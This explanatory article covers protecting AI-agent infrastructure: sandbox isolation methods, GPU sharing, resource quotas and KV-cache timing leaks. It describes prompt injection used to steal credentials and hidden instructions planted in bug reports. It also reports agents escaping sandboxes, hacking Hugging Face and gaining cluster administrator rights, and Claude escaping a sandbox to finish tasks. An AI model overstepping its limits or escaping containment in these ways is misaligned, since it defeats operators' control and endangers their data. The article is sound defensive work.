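# Protecting the compute, memory, storage and networks that AI agents run on

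## What an AI agent runs on and who might attack it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools over many steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. It can open files, write and run programs, query databases or send money, whereas a chatbot only returns text. An agent runs on ordinary computing resources: the processors that run programs (compute), the memory that holds data while a program uses it, the disks and databases that keep data afterwards (storage), and the networks between them. Protecting this infrastructure means limiting what an agent can do with it and stopping other people from reading, altering or disabling what runs on it.

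Protecting the infrastructure that agents run on matters more as companies give agents more access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, which it would have refused to do twelve months earlier. The company splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage, often called the blast radius, grows as agents become more capable. Infrastructure protection mainly limits the damage.

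### A claims agent and the machines under it

A hypothetical health insurer gives part of its claims work to an agent. The agent reads the medical records that come with a claim, writes and runs short programs to list and total the treatments, looks up how the insurer settled similar cases, and can order a payment. In a real case, the American health insurer Oscar Health automated a clinical-records workflow with OpenAI's software kit for building agents, its engineer Rachael Burns says in OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026). The hypothetical agent's ability to order payments is the one power Burns does not mention.

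The insurer is the deployer because it puts the agent to use and decides what the agent may access. A provider is an organisation that owns or runs the machines. Its customers are tenants when their programs share its hardware.

The kernel is the core of each machine's operating system and controls all access to the hardware. A program that needs to open a file or send data makes a request to the kernel, which allows or refuses it. Anyone who controls the kernel can therefore normally read and change whatever runs on top of it.

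Providers commonly use containers or virtual machines to keep programs apart on one machine. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel. It starts quickly and adds little overhead, but a flaw in that kernel can expose the host and every other container on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside one virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host or other virtual machines. A sandbox is any execution environment that restricts which files, devices and networks a program can use. Engineers build sandboxes from containers, virtual machines or both.

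An encryption key is a secret value that turns readable data into unreadable data and back. Encryption reduces what must be kept secret from a whole archive to one short key, but whoever holds the key can read the archive. It works well for data at rest on a disk and in transit over a network. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor ordinarily needs it in readable form. Trusted execution environments, regions that the processor shields from the host's software, are designed to protect data in use.

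### One step through the system

A step starts in the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop. The harness collects the instructions, the claim and the record of earlier steps, and sends them over the network to the model server, a machine with graphics processors (GPUs) that holds the model. The server returns text, which may contain a request to run a program on the hospital's invoices. The program runs only after the harness passes the request on. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, every such request in Anthropic's hosted agent service consists of a tool name and an input, and returns a string of text.

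The program then runs in the tool sandbox, which contains the records for this claim. To compare the claim with earlier cases, the agent also needs a memory store. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the documentation for its kit, describes one made of plain files. The software adds a short summary to the model's input at the start of each run. When past work looks relevant, the agent searches a longer file and opens detailed notes. Other systems use a vector store, a database that finds stored text by similarity of meaning.

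To pay the claimant, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that another system accepts as proof of permission. Anthropic's service keeps credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. When the model requests an external tool, a separate proxy program receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and makes the call itself. Neither the sandbox nor the harness holds the credential at any point. The harness writes the result to the session log, which is also outside the sandbox, and the loop begins again. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes a typical agent's loop as ending when the agent reaches its goal, uses up its budget or refuses to continue.

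Anthropic first put the harness, the session and the sandbox into one container, with the credentials beside the code that Claude wrote. An attacker who used prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in text that the agent reads, only had to get Claude to read its own environment to steal the tokens, and could then use them to open new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic responded by moving the tokens out of reach. It chose not to rely on the obvious remedy of giving each token narrower powers, because that assumes there are things a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep improving. The change also cut the median delay before the first output by roughly 60%, since a session no longer waits for a container that it may never use.

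OpenAI recommends the same separation, but notes that running the harness inside the sandbox can be convenient for prototypes. Separate parts can also belong to different organisations. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced an arrangement in which the loop stays on Anthropic's machines while the tools run on the customer's own infrastructure or at a sandbox company such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. Anthropic still hosts the memory store, according to its *Security model*, and the customer's sandbox holds a working copy during the session. If the program that manages the sandbox exits without running its clean-up routine, the copy stays behind and the customer has to delete it. For the insurer, the parts might divide as follows.

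| Part | What an attacker would find there | Who might run it |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | The claim and medical records in readable form; the model itself | Model developer, or a cloud provider |
| Harness and session log | The full history of the claim; the power to issue tool requests | Model developer or insurer |
| Tool sandbox | Working copies of records; a place to run code | Insurer or sandbox company |
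| Memory store | Details of earlier claimants; notes that influence later decisions | Model developer, database company or insurer |
| Credential store and proxy | Access to the payment system and the records database | Model developer, sandbox company or insurer |
| Network | Traffic between all the parts; routes to other systems | Cloud provider and insurer |

### What counts as infrastructure protection

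Infrastructure protection consists of limits and guarantees that hold whatever the model outputs, even if it misunderstands or doesn't follow its instructions. For example, a limit might let the claims sandbox connect only to the records database, and a guarantee might be that no other tenant can read the sandbox's memory.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for a layer of this kind, saying that conventional, checkable code should block prohibited actions "regardless of what the LLM produces". Their paper, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, is the AI company Perplexity's response to a request for information from NIST, the American standards institute. Dehghantanha likewise treats the model as an "untrusted code generator", but he lists its weights among the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system, along with the sandbox, the secret store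 and the pipeline that indexes private documents. These positions are compatible, because an operator should protect the model from tampering and still not rely on what an untampered model writes.

Model-level defences instead rely on training models to give the operator's instructions priority over text from a web page or document, and newer models generally do this better. But the software joins the instructions and the other text into one sequence before the model processes them, so this priority is, as Li and colleagues put it, a learned convention and not a hard guarantee. Training makes harmful outputs rarer but cannot limit the harm when one occurs. The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) likewise cautions against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards, though it covers testing agents, not using them in production.

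Authorising an individual action lies closer to infrastructure, so the two need to be distinguished carefully. Whether the agent may pay a particular claimant a particular amount is an insurance question, and the firewall lacks the information to determine the answer. Li and colleagues put spending limits and lists of permitted tools in the same deterministic layer as the sandbox, which makes some sense because ordinary code enforces all of them. The infrastructure's narrower job here is to make sure that every payment passes through the program that checks it, since a payment limit does little if code in the sandbox can reach the bank by another route.

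Human approval gives less protection than it seems to. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two authorised attacks by IBM researchers on commercial agent products in 2025. One product proposed fixes for software bugs, and its developers considered that a user who tagged a bug report for the agent had consented to everything the agent did next. The testers put instructions in the report that the agent received but the web page didn't display, so the user approved something different from what the agent read. People also tire of frequent approval requests and start accepting them without looking.

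A requirement, the control that meets it and the evidence that the control works are separate, and organisations often have one without the others. For the insurer, a requirement might be that code in the claims sandbox must not send medical records outside the company. The control would be an egress rule, which restricts the outside addresses the sandbox can contact. The evidence would be the record of a test in which someone tried and failed to connect to an outside address from inside the sandbox.

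The developers of the bug-fixing product lacked that last part. Their cloud set-up had logging and monitoring, and they considered it secure because it had already hosted other applications. Eykholt and colleagues connected from the agent's container to their own server, and could also reach storage that held copies of other customers' code. The earlier applications had not revealed these gaps because they did not run code that an outsider could influence. The second product's container also had no outbound restrictions, and files survived from one container to the next, which could expose one user's work to another.

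Divided ownership makes it harder to get evidence of what is running. Anthropic does not inspect the sandbox software that its customers supply, and could not detect tampering with it. Some hardware can provide such evidence through remote attestation, a signed statement of which code is running in which environment. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) notes that a model poisoned before installation will still pass attestation, because it is the model that the statement describes.

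### How agents differ from web services

Agents run on the same containers, networks and credential systems as ordinary web services, and Eykholt and colleagues stress that many of the weaknesses found in agents are old ones. But who can exploit these weaknesses and how far an exploit can reach have changed, so the protections used for web services may not be enough.

In a web service, developers write, test and install the code, and a customer's request selects among functions that already exist. The claims agent writes a new program for each claim, and the text of the claim influences what the program does, so nobody can review the code in advance. Forough and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a control plane that data can manipulate, meaning that the component that decides which tool to call bases its decision on the documents it is processing. A login check does not stop this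 attack, because the malicious document arrives through a legitimate channel.

An agent's exposure grows with time. A web request usually finishes within seconds, while Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* recommends the service for tasks that run for minutes or hours with many tool calls. Over such a session the sandbox fills with records, intermediate files and tool results, and memory carries part of this into later sessions. An attacker who breaks in while the agent is processing its hundredth claim can therefore also get data from the previous ninety-nine. Many agents also hold standing credentials, which stay valid between tasks, so a thief can use a stolen one long after the session has ended.

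Office computers give employees fairly broad powers because most people act in good faith, fear the consequences of an audit, and work slowly. Li and colleagues point out that agents exercise similar powers at machine speed. A dishonest claims clerk might push through a few false payments before a colleague noticed, but an agent could order thousands before anyone opened the log. The system therefore has to enforce limits as each payment is made.

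### Five adversaries

Security engineers sort harm into three kinds. A breach of confidentiality lets someone read what they should not. A breach of integrity changes data, code or actions without authorization. A loss of availability means the system does not work when its users need it.

**An outsider** has no legitimate access to the machines. The simplest way in is through text, such as a sentence that a claimant hides in a doctor's letter. An outsider can also attack through the supply chain, by altering a software package that the sandbox installs. Some attacks don't depend on the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, that let an attacker run code on the user's machine after one click. An outsider threatens confidentiality by leaking records and integrity by causing false payments. Availability also suffers if the attacker traps the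 agent in costly loops, which Dehghantanha calls "Denial of Cash".

**Another tenant** rents capacity on the same hardware. Confidentiality is the main concern, because this tenant can infer secrets from the timing of a shared processor cache or find data that an earlier program left behind. Forough and colleagues give the example of LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability through which one tenant could reconstruct another's conversation with a language model from data left in GPU memory. A tenant can also harm availability by taking so much capacity that the insurer's work stalls, and one who breaks out of a container may be able to alter the insurer's data.

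**The provider or its staff** control the hypervisor, the management interfaces and the storage snapshots, as does a criminal who steals an administrator's login. Any of them can violate confidentiality by reading unprotected memory, and integrity by changing a tool's result before it reaches the harness. Encrypted disks help little if the provider also holds the keys. Availability depends on the provider regardless, since encryption can't prevent it from shutting down a machine. The insurer in the table uses several such providers, each of which can see different parts of the system.

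**Someone with physical access** can remove a disk, attach equipment to the memory or replace a component, which can compromise confidentiality and integrity. Attacking availability takes less skill, since cutting the power or stealing the machine is enough. Forough and colleagues treat invasive physical attacks as a risk that trusted execution environments do not fully remove. The danger is greater for a computer in a clinic's back office than for one in a guarded data centre.

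**The agent itself** becomes an adversary when an attacker hijacks it or when it pursues its task in a way nobody wanted. In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, during an evaluation. OpenAI then strengthened its test environments, but another agent got out of one in September, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) described further cases, involving financial, medical and government data, that came to light only months afterwards. The agents in the July and September cases were under test and had no customer's work to do. An agent in production starts with more access. The claims agent, for example, already has the records open and a path to the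 payment system, so confidentiality, integrity and availability are all at stake. A harmful command has the same effect on the infrastructure whether it came from an attacker's instruction or the agent's own plan, because the same process issues it with the same permissions.

A measure that stops one of these adversaries may not stop another. A trusted execution environment can keep the provider's staff from reading the claims agent's memory, but it will still run the agent after an attacker has hijacked it. An ordinary sandbox protects the host from the agent but leaves the agent exposed to whoever controls the host.

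## Compute: separating the agent from the host and from other workloads

A workload is the set of running programs and data that belongs to one agent or one agent session. Workloads on the same machine always share something, such as a kernel, a hypervisor or a processor cache. An attacker who controls one workload can reach another only through something that both use. "If it's shared, it's vulnerable," a speaker named Kaiser said in an article in Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure. The most useful way to compare isolation methods is therefore by what two workloads still share.

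The methods differ mainly in which software handles a program's requests. A system call is a request to the kernel. A device request goes to hardware such as a disk or network card, normally through the kernel. The more of these requests reach software shared with other workloads, the more chances an attacker has to find a flaw in that software.

### From a restricted process to a dedicated machine

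The lightest method runs the agent's code as an ordinary process and restricts the requests it can make to the kernel. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes such a tool for Linux workstations. Before the program starts, Sandlock gives the kernel fixed rules about which folders, network ports and system calls the program may use. Some decisions depend on details known only at runtime, such as the address the program is trying to reach, so the kernel passes those calls to a supervisor program. The supervisor copies the request, checks the copy and carries out the operation itself, so the program can't swap in a different address after the check.

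Sandlock adds very little overhead. On a six-core workstation it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial program, and the database Redis ran as fast as it did without a sandbox. In a Docker container, Redis reached about 76% of that speed. Calls that go through Sandlock's supervisor are slower. A small network exchange took 55 microseconds, up from 20. But every workload still shares the host kernel. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock does not defend against kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with few emulated devices, when tenants may be hostile.

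Restrictions on system calls are harder to bypass than restrictions on command names. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a bug-fixing product that accepted only approved shell commands. Some of those commands could start other programs, which let the testers run whatever they wanted.

A container also gives its processes their own view of the files, the network and the other processes on the machine, but their system calls still go to the shared host kernel. Containers use little memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, and 512 of them took up 5% of one large server's memory.

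gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs in user space, meaning that it is an ordinary program without the host kernel's powers. When code in the sandbox tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the call and handles it in its own kernel, according to Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*, a guide from a project for running agents on Kubernetes. (Kubernetes is software that places and manages containers across many machines.) gVisor itself still has to ask the host kernel for some things, so workloads continue to share that kernel, but an attacker has far fewer ways to reach it.

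The extra step takes time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, puts gVisor's overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and 20% to 40% for reading files in sequence. The delay hardly mattered because the agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from the model. It would matter more to a claims agent that reads thousands of scanned pages. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in its chat product. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three different open-source agents and their model server in separate gVisor sandboxes.

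A microVM has its own full kernel, which handles system calls from the programs inside it. Only device requests leave the microVM, and they go to the virtual machine monitor, a host program that emulates a disk, a network card and little else. *SideKernel* (2026) argues for microVMs because this design makes the small monitor, rather than the whole host kernel, the main target for an attacker inside. The separation is incomplete because on Linux the hypervisor is usually part of the host kernel.

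Firecracker, the microVM software behind Amazon's Lambda service, starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox built on Firecracker, considers that fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside a similar lightweight virtual machine, and Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* explains that an operator can select it with a single setting. Since nothing else depends on the kernel inside the virtual machine, the agent can safely have more freedom there. Docker gives an agent administrator rights inside its microVM, but by default it also shares the user's working folder with the agent, which can change the files directly.

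A full virtual machine works the same way but imitates more hardware, so it takes longer to start and has more code that could contain a flaw. Anthropic chose one for Cowork, its desktop agent for office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands. At first the agent's loop also ran inside the virtual machine, and any failure during start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing, because the virtual machine blocked monitoring from outside.

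On a dedicated machine, the workload shares no kernel, hypervisor, memory or processor with anyone else. It may still share the network, remote storage and the provider's management systems. Programs run at full speed, but the deployer pays for the whole machine even while the agent waits for a model's response.

The start-up times in the table are approximate and come from Wang and Zheng. They benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker themselves, so the gVisor and Firecracker figures are rougher. The last column comes from a benchmark in which Agent Sandbox ran Chrome browsers on one type of cloud machine with 8 virtual processors and 30 GB of memory. The machine could move idle memory to a fast disk (swap).

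| Method | What answers a system call | What two workloads still share | Start-up | Sandboxes per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Host kernel, after a filter | Host kernel, processor | 6 ms | Not tested |
| Container | Host kernel | Host kernel, processor | 300 ms | 200 |
| gVisor | A kernel in user space | Host kernel, through fewer calls; processor | 200 ms | 160 |
| MicroVM | Its own kernel | Hypervisor, processor | 100 ms (Firecracker) | 50 or 20 (Kata) |
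| Full virtual machine | Its own kernel | Hypervisor, more emulated devices, processor | A full boot | Not tested |
| Dedicated machine | Its own kernel | Network, management systems | A full boot, if not already running | 1 |

Kata reached 50 sandboxes with one virtual machine monitor and 20 with another. Its virtual machines ran inside a cloud virtual machine, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The figure of 200 containers also makes containers look better than they performed, because the slowest browsers took about four and a half minutes to become ready.

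Memory use is a more lasting problem than start-up time. Starting a new pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes manages, adds about a second, and Agent Sandbox avoids this wait by keeping a pool of sandboxes running (Kubernetes, 2026). Agent Sandbox's *Performance Assessment* reports that one such pool can replace about 70 to 85 used sandboxes per second. But the waiting sandboxes take up memory, and the gap between 200 containers and 50 microVMs remains.

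None of these methods hides a workload from whoever controls the host, which is the purpose of confidential virtual machines.

### Hardening the sandbox

An operator who has picked an isolation method still has many settings to get right. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), published in October, describes a reference architecture for agents that run on Kubernetes and help manage it. The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. It has seven technical layers: identity, authorisation, isolated execution, network rules, checks on tool calls, protection of data and secrets, and detection. The isolation layer includes a complete example of a hardened sandbox.

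Agent Sandbox takes a complementary approach. Its *Overview* explains that the project creates, pauses and deletes sandboxes but leaves isolation to gVisor or Kata. The project also supplies a rule set, the *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)*, that makes Kubernetes reject any sandbox with unsafe settings. The two share most settings, but not all.

| Setting | What it prevents | Podala Narasimha's example | Agent Sandbox's policy |
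|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor or Kata | Direct attacks on the host kernel | Yes | Yes, gVisor only |
| Unprivileged user | Code running as the administrator | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only system files | Code replacing programs that later steps will use | Yes | Not required |
| All capabilities dropped | Use of single administrator powers, such as changing network settings | Yes | Yes |
| System-call filter | Calls that normal programs rarely need | Yes | Not required |
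| Processor and memory limits | One sandbox starving the others | 1 processor, 1 GiB | Any limit |
| Disk limit | Code filling the host's disk | 512 MiB | Not required |
| Process limit | Code starting processes without end | Not set | Not required |
| No Kubernetes token | Code giving orders to the cluster | Yes | Yes |

Linux divides the administrator's power into pieces called capabilities. A process can hold some of them without being the administrator, so a sandbox needs to drop them as well as run under an unprivileged user. The agent still needs somewhere to work if the system files are read-only, so Podala Narasimha gives it one writable folder of limited size. Both columns omit process limits because Kubernetes sets them for each machine, not in the description of each sandbox. An operator who copies either example therefore has to add that limit separately.

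Agent Sandbox's policy also forbids a sandbox from using the host's network, seeing the host's processes or opening the host's folders. With access to the host's network, code in the sandbox could query the cloud provider's metadata service, which can return credentials. The policy applies the same rules to helper containers that run before or beside the main one, since an attacker could otherwise hide a privileged container among them.

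Each session should get a fresh sandbox, which the operator deletes afterwards. Podala Narasimha warns that sharing a sandbox between users lets one session contaminate the next. The second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested had this fault and did very little filtering of system calls.

Kubernetes applies all these settings from outside the sandbox, so code inside it can't simply turn them off. Agent software often lacks this separation. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw. In all of them, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed outside input.

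There is still little evidence that these configurations work. Agent Sandbox runs automated tests of its policy on one correct sandbox and 17 faulty ones, and Kubernetes accepts the correct one and rejects the rest. The tests confirm that the policy catches mistakes in the settings, but they don't include any attempt to break out of the correct sandbox. Podala Narasimha evaluates the architecture only on paper, by mapping ten types of threat to the layers that counter them and reasoning through four attacks. In one, the agent writes a script that tries to steal a token and then attack the kernel. The script would find no token, a monitoring program would kill it for looking, gVisor or Kata would stand between it and the host kernel, and it would have no network connection for sending anything out. Podala Narasimha proposes switching off the upper layers to test whether each lower one holds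 alone, but has not yet done so.

### Graphics processors

GPUs complicate the scale, because programs control them through a driver, a large piece of software that accepts complex requests and usually runs inside the kernel. Many tool sandboxes don't need a GPU. The claims agent can total invoices on an ordinary processor, and code in a sandbox without GPU access can't attack the driver. The model server needs a GPU, and so do agents that train models or analyse images. An operator can give them access to one in three ways.

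Whole-device assignment gives one virtual machine exclusive use of a GPU. The driver runs inside that virtual machine, and a hardware unit on the host restricts which parts of memory the GPU can access. Before the GPU goes to the next tenant, the provider has to clear its memory and check its firmware. Whole-device assignment is expensive because the GPU sits idle whenever its one user has no work for it.

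Hardware partitioning splits a GPU into fixed parts. Nvidia's version, Multi-Instance GPU, allows up to seven parts, each with its own processing units and share of memory and cache. A workload in one part can't take another's memory or slow it down much. The parts still share the chip and its firmware, and containers on the same host also share the driver.

With time-sharing, workloads take turns on the whole device. This makes the best use of a GPU when each workload needs it only occasionally, but gives the weakest protection. One workload can use up the memory that another needs, and a crash can affect both. The next workload may also be able to read any data that the hardware or driver fails to clear between turns, much as in the LeftoverLocals vulnerability.

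Sharing the host's GPU driver can undo part of the benefit of a stronger sandbox. When gVisor gives a container access to an Nvidia GPU, it forwards many of the requests to the host's driver, so the agent can again try to exploit flaws in that driver. Container toolkits, which connect a container to the GPU when it starts, add another risk because they need high privileges on the host. In 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's toolkit, since fixed, that let a malicious container image take control of the host. Anyone who offers GPUs to untrusted agents should patch the driver and the toolkit as urgently as the kernel. If tenants don't trust each other, giving each one a separate virtual machine with a whole GPU is safer.

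### Quotas and runaway agents

An agent can take down a machine without escaping its sandbox. If it fills the memory or starts processes in an endless loop, other workloads on the machine slow down or crash. Linux prevents this with control groups, which cap the resources a group of processes can use. Memory has a soft cap and a hard cap. When a group exceeds the soft cap, the kernel slows it down and tries to reclaim memory. If the group reaches the hard cap and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group.

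These limits are hard to choose for agents because their resource use spikes. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a coding agent's memory and processor use during 144 task runs, 111 with one model and 33 with another. The agent's own software needed about 185 MB, but the programs it started caused spikes that lasted a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. A hard limit at the peak would leave over 90% of the reserved memory unused most of the time. A limit near the average would kill the session during its first spike, and the agent would lose everything it had worked out so far.

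Repetition is a poor sign that an agent is stuck. Zheng and colleagues found that 85% of runs with one model and 97% with the other included at least three attempts in a row at the same test. One agent repeated a test 56 times. A rule that stopped agents after three attempts in a row would have interrupted most runs.

They suggest giving each tool call its own control group within the session's group, and slowing or freezing a call that uses too many resources before killing it. To test this, they replayed the memory use of three recorded sessions, which together needed about 1,233 MB, under a 1,100 MB limit. The kernel killed one session when their controls were off, but all three finished when they were on, and the highest-priority session took only 2.8% longer. The replay ran at 50 times normal speed on a modified kernel, so it is unclear how well the method would work with live agents.

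Limits on each sandbox don't help if the operator admits too many sandboxes. In Agent Sandbox's benchmark without swap, all the browsers ran properly when 120 were started, but only 149 of 200 did, and only 111 of 240. An attacker who can open sessions freely could therefore shut out other customers without exceeding any sandbox's limits, so each tenant also needs a quota. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports similar failures with Firecracker on hosts with 8 to 16 GB of memory, where only 20% to 70% of attempts succeeded without admission control. Its scheduler takes memory back from microVMs that are waiting for a model's answer, and it finished the work three to four times faster than a system that reserved memory for each agent.

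*TideSand* (2026) shows that agents use the processor in bursts but hold their memory while they wait, which makes waiting agents a good target for savings. Some of the systems it surveys also save memory by sharing what different sandboxes have in common. This can weaken isolation, because small timing differences in shared memory can reveal what another workload has stored. An operator should allow sharing only among sandboxes of the same tenant.

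Processor and memory limits also don't cap the bill for model use, or the number of payments a looping claims agent could order. Podala Narasimha adds budgets for tool calls, changes to the system, model tokens and money. A circuit breaker stops the agent and calls a person when repairs to the same object keep failing, when the system has refused several requests, or when a change has not improved the problem that prompted it. The last condition could catch a loop in which every action succeeds.

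### The agent as an attacker already inside

Several authors argue that operators should treat an agent with strong hacking skills as an attacker who is already inside, rather than start from the usual aim of keeping attackers out. The argument has four premises.

1. The agent already has what an intruder works to get. It can run code of its own choice on the operator's machine. Eykholt and colleagues call this a "controllable insider threat".
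2. Nobody can guarantee whose purposes the code will serve. An attacker may have hijacked the agent through a document. Even without an attacker, Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox in order to finish a task.
3. Every isolation method contains flaws that its developers have not found. Podala Narasimha lists vulnerabilities in gVisor and Kata themselves among the risks that remain after all seven layers.
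4. A skilled agent can find and use some of these flaws while it works. In tests during 2026, AI agents with strong hacking skills got out of ordinary virtual machines, and the security expert Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, agreed that such machines are not enough to contain them.

The operator should therefore decide what to put on the host, beside the sandbox and within its network assuming that the agent may reach it. This is a design assumption and does not imply that most agents are hostile. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, likewise expects agents to probe their containers.

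The claim about skill is the easiest to dispute. The model behind a claims agent may be much weaker at hacking than the ones in the tests, and Anthropic says the hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters in its products have been dependable. The part that failed was a network proxy Anthropic had written itself. But deployers replace their models far more often than their infrastructure, so a sandbox that is adequate for today's model may soon hold a much more skilled one. It makes sense to choose isolation strong enough for the most capable model the deployer expects to run.

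Defenders can respond in several ways without giving up on sandboxes, and one is to patch faster. The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts that after agents under test misused an internal server, OpenAI rebuilt it in early July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July the agents had administrator rights on a research cluster. This doesn't prove that they used that flaw, but a routine update would have fixed it. Patching can't help against flaws that nobody has reported, and the agents had found several of those too.

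Reducing the attack surface, the amount of code an attacker can reach, helps against unknown flaws. An ordinary virtual machine emulates many devices, most of which an agent never needs. Firecracker emulates only a few, so the result for ordinary virtual machines doesn't show how well a minimal one would resist attack. An operator can quickly lose the advantage of a smaller attack surface by adding a GPU or a shared folder.

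Isolation layers help if they fail independently. Running gVisor inside a virtual machine forces an attacker to find a flaw in each, whereas a single kernel bug defeats two containers that share a kernel. Anthropic's desktop virtual machine had six main isolation mechanisms, but only two were outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent gained full control of it. An operator should therefore count the layers that would still work after the one inside them has failed.

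Dedicated hardware runs no other tenant's workloads, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox takes over a machine that holds no other tenant's data. The operator can then erase the machine and start again. The insurer might find this worth the price for an agent that tests its software for security holes, but probably not for one that adds up invoices. A separate machine does not restrict the connections and credentials that the agent legitimately has. If the machine can reach the payment system, an agent that has taken over the machine can try to reach that system too.

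## Memory: protecting data while it is being processed

A sandbox limits what a program can do, but the program's data is still readable in memory while the program runs. Data in use is the data a program is currently processing, whether it is in the processor's registers and caches, in main memory or on a graphics card.

Developers also call the notes an agent keeps between sessions its "memory". Those notes are files or database entries, so they are data at rest until the agent's software copies some of them into working memory. An operator can encrypt the stored notes like any other file, but has to protect working memory while programs are using it.

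### How much of a session sits in GPU memory

Most of a long session's working memory is on the model server. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it stores intermediate results that it needs again for every later token, and these make up the KV cache. Each layer of the model has several key-value heads, and each head stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. For a model with 80 layers, 8 heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, the size per token is

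2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes.

A session of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 33 GB, or two fifths of the memory of an 80 GB Nvidia H100 GPU. The text itself would fit in less than a megabyte.

For the claims agent, this cache covers the medical records, the results of earlier tool calls and the model's own reasoning. Someone who copies the cache and has the same model can recover much of the text, so the cache needs the same protection as the records. It may stay in memory for a long time, since the server can keep it while the agent waits for a tool. When the caches of many sessions no longer fit on the GPU, the server can move some of them to main memory. The GPU, main memory and the link between them then all need protection.

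### Leaks between tenants

The simplest leak is data that an earlier program left behind. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that several GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear a small, fast area called local memory between programs. An attacker on the same machine could copy its contents with fewer than ten lines of code. On one AMD card, each question to a 7-billion-parameter model leaked about 181 MB. The attacker used this data to identify which open model the victim was running, then collected the input to the model's last layer and repeated the final calculation to get the model's answer.

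The remedy is to overwrite the memory with zeros before another program can use it. Programmers can add this step to their GPU code, but the compiler may remove it because nothing later in the program uses the zeros. Having the driver or the hardware clear the memory is safer. Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for some of their devices, and Nvidia said its GPUs were not affected.

Shared prompt caches leak information through response times. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse the KV cache for that part, so the answer starts sooner. An attacker who knows the insurer's standard claim form could send it with "asthma" as the diagnosis, then with "diabetes", and so on. An unusually fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

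Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a long prompt from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account. They compared the response times with those for new prompts. Seven providers shared cached prompts among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings, so the results describe the services at the time of testing.

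A separate cache for each tenant removes this leak, but estimates of how much of caching's benefit is lost differ widely. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that this kind of isolation made ordinary users of a 14-billion-parameter model wait about 45% longer for the first token. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) estimates that providers can keep 93% of the benefit if customers share the cache only for the common opening of their prompts. In this design, a secret value for each customer changes the cache's labels from the point where the prompts begin to differ. Addagada measured the leak on real hardware but tested the defence only in simulation.

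Yan and Zhang propose sharing the cache and hiding the time difference instead. An attacker has to try many different continuations of the same text, which ordinary users rarely do. Yan and Zhang's software counts these continuations and, once there are too many, delays the answers so that they arrive as late as they would without the cache. This reduced three known attacks to little better than guessing, and the GPU could still skip the repeated work. But it doesn't hide the time difference for the attacker's first few guesses, which could be enough to reveal a diagnosis if only a few are plausible. Separate caches are therefore safer for medical records. They would probably also slow an agent down less than these averages suggest, since much of the text it reuses comes from earlier steps of its own session.

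Splitting a GPU into hardware partitions does not stop every timing leak. Nvidia's GH200 combines a processor and a GPU, and automatically moves often-used data from main memory to the GPU. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that all partitions share the counters that trigger these moves and the driver that carries them out. A program in one partition could time the moves of its own data to estimate how many tokens a model in another partition was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Nvidia replied that the leak was too coarse to count as a security issue.

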